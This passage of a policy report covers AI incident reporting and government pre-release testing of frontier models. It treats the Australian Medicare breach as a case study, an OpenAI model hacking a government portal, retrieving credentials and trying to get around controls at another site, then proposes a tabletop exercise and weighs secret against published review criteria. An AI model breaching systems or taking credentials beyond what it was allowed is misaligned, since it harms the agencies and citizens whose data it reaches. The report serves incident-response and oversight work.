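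Necessary checking took up some of the nine days. The minister responsible, Katy Gallagher, said the inbox received hoaxes and that staff looked at it once a day. A message from a known contact would have needed less checking. The AI institute waited longest because nobody had thought to call it. When an adviser asked on 19 September whether the agency had involved the institute, its security chief said it had not, because his team had concentrated on verifying and containing the flaw.

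A fast notice is more likely to contain mistakes. OpenAI's email reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, and a briefing for the minister repeated this on 18 September. Ten days later, OpenAI reported in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that the model had retrieved some credentials. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that Marles had also called the model's contact with three other government sites "entirely normal". OpenAI later described an exposed access key at one site and failed attempts to get around the controls at another.

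If reviewers treat every correction as a failure, companies will learn to delay their reports. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary hearing in October that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* reports that the company had told the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours the week before. That is much faster than 29 days, if the 48 hours ran from discovery, but it is only one case and it happened during a scandal.

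In November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident. The review recommended that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound" reporting and suggested legal protection for developers that promptly report incidents and near misses, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* noted that the length of the reporting period was still unclear. If the period starts when a developer discovers an incident, even a one-hour deadline would not shorten the 54 days, and it would give developers a reason not to look for incidents. The reviewer should therefore track detection and notification separately.

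### A tabletop exercise

Real warnings are rare, so the agencies and institutes also need to practise handling them. Cyber security agencies already advise organisations to test their response plans and train their teams before an incident, according to Cyber Daily. In a tabletop exercise, the people who would handle a warning work through an invented one together while observers time their decisions.

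This example exercise takes three hours, half of which is for discussion afterwards. In the scenario, a model is ten days from release. The players are a tester from the institute, the chemical agency's duty officer and one of its specialists, the official who settles disputes, a safety manager from the developer, a lawyer who knows the secrecy rules, and someone from a chemical supplier. They don't know in advance what the signal will be.

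| Simulated day | What the organisers announce | What the players must decide | Minutes allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a Friday evening) | The model can rescue a purification step that usually fails | Whom to tell, and in how much detail | 15 |
| 2 | The institute's usual contact at the agency has left | Who may read the result instead | 10 |
| 4 | A second team can't reproduce the result | Whether to keep, downgrade or withdraw the warning | 25 |
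| 6 | The model is also unusually good with toxins | Whether the chemical or the biological agency leads | 15 |
| 8 | The developer won't delay the release | What to tell suppliers, and when | 25 |

The question for day 6 has caused trouble in real planning. Australia's crisis framework assigns a lead to each type of hazard, but AI incidents don't fit neatly into any of those types, as Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* points out.

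The organisers of an exercise should write down beforehand what counts as failure. The exchange fails if time runs out before anyone can say who makes the decision, if the specialist who knows which step matters never sees the result, or if a player sends restricted details to someone who isn't allowed to have them. It also fails if the supplier gets a warning it can't act on. A wrong guess about the chemistry isn't a failure if the players said how unsure they were. In some exercises the signal should turn out to be false, so that players don't learn that raising the alarm is always right.

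Participants in an exercise are awake, in the same room and expecting trouble, so they will usually respond better than they would to a real incident on a Friday evening. The organisers can correct for this by occasionally sending an unannounced message, marked as a test, to the real contact address and timing the first human reply. A test like this at Services Australia could have shown, long before OpenAI used the inbox, that it was checked only once a day.

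### Criticism of the unpublished framework

Members of an exchange can collect these figures themselves, but outsiders can judge only what somebody publishes. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the Trump administration's unpublished framework for early access to models does not require the government or the companies to publish results or say whether they took part. Altman said that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and that the process was "productive", but a hospital cannot tell from that whether the reviewers would have caught a problem. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, wrote to the White House asking it to release the framework.

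De Mooy proposes judging the framework by whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could answer five questions.

- What makes a model covered?
- How long can a review last, and what happens when the time runs out?
- Who decides which organisations get early access, and by what criteria?
- What can a developer do if it thinks a decision is wrong?
- What will the public learn, and when?

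The June order answers only part of the second question, by setting a 30-day limit. De Mooy points out that it doesn't define when the period starts or what justifies an extension. On the third question, she counts roughly 100 organisations with access by August and notes that there are no published criteria for choosing them. She would also limit reviewers to five possible outcomes, ranging between permission to proceed and a restriction under a named law.

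These questions test whether the process is fair and predictable. A government could answer all five and still clear a dangerous model because its test was poor, so a reviewer also needs the measures of speed and missed events.

### The case for secrecy

Published thresholds are easier for developers to game, and they could help adversaries. A foreign laboratory would learn which abilities American officials fear most. If the government also named the covered models, thieves would know which ones to steal.

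Semafor acknowledges that nobody uses secret tests to approve medicines or cars, but argues that the government has little to hide yet because the science is too young. It compares today's models to 1920s aircraft, which took decades of research and regulation to make safe. On this view, the framework mainly gives the government early notice of what is coming, and anything it learns about cyber attack and defence is worth keeping private.

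The worry about adversaries is convincing for test questions and exact scores, but much weaker for broad categories of capability. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish descriptions of the capabilities that trigger their strictest protections, so a spy would learn little from a similar government list. The science is immature, which is a good reason not to fix a number in law. It is also a reason to let more people check the tests, because new methods contain more mistakes.

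### Independent assessors and criteria for partners

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) objects that the NSA director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch errors. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and a center run by the non-profit MITRE, as outside assessors. These centers have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

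This would make the assessors independent of the companies but not of the government. The Defense Department, which oversees the NSA, would choose the centers and already pays for work at them, so an assessor would probably report a technical error but might hesitate to say that the whole test was misconceived. It would help if assessors also sent their reports to a congressional committee.

The Federation accepts that assessors would add time and cost, but thinks the increase would be manageable. Assessors could save time by examining the test itself every few months and rechecking only a sample of models, so most reviews would still have their full 30 days.

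Under the second proposal, NIST would consult the NSA and CISA and publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. A small team that maintains widely used software could then qualify on the same terms as a large bank, and a hospital that was turned down could find out why. Publishing the criteria reveals little to an attacker. The government could keep the partners' names secret, since attackers could use them to choose targets.

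### Publishing part of the process

Public thresholds with secret tests are harder to arrange for AI than for encryption. Anyone can check the length of an encryption key, but finding out whether a model can break into a defended network takes a test. The computing power used in training is easier to check, and a developer knows it in advance. But a developer can stay just under a computing threshold, and additional training that takes little computing power can later give the model new abilities. De Mooy would therefore use computing power only to decide which models need a closer look.

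She also wants yearly statistics on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. These would show whether reviews always ran late, but not whether the government had cleared a model it shouldn't have.

Legislators can see more than the public, though few have staff who can judge a model test. De Mooy proposes notifying Congress or an inspector general whenever the reviewers fail to report, and letting the framework expire after repeated failures unless Congress renews it.

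Australia's experience suggests that legislators can learn a lot from documents that contain few technical secrets. In 2024, the national audit office rated the design of Services Australia's procedures for handling cyber incidents only "partly effective", according to IDM's *ANAO Report finds Cybersecurity shortcomings*. After the Medicare breach, the government withheld the findings of its review, but a senator's request produced almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. The times in the table above come from those pages. A congressional committee could ask for a similar record of every American warning, showing the date each office received it and what the office did next, without the model's name or the test questions.
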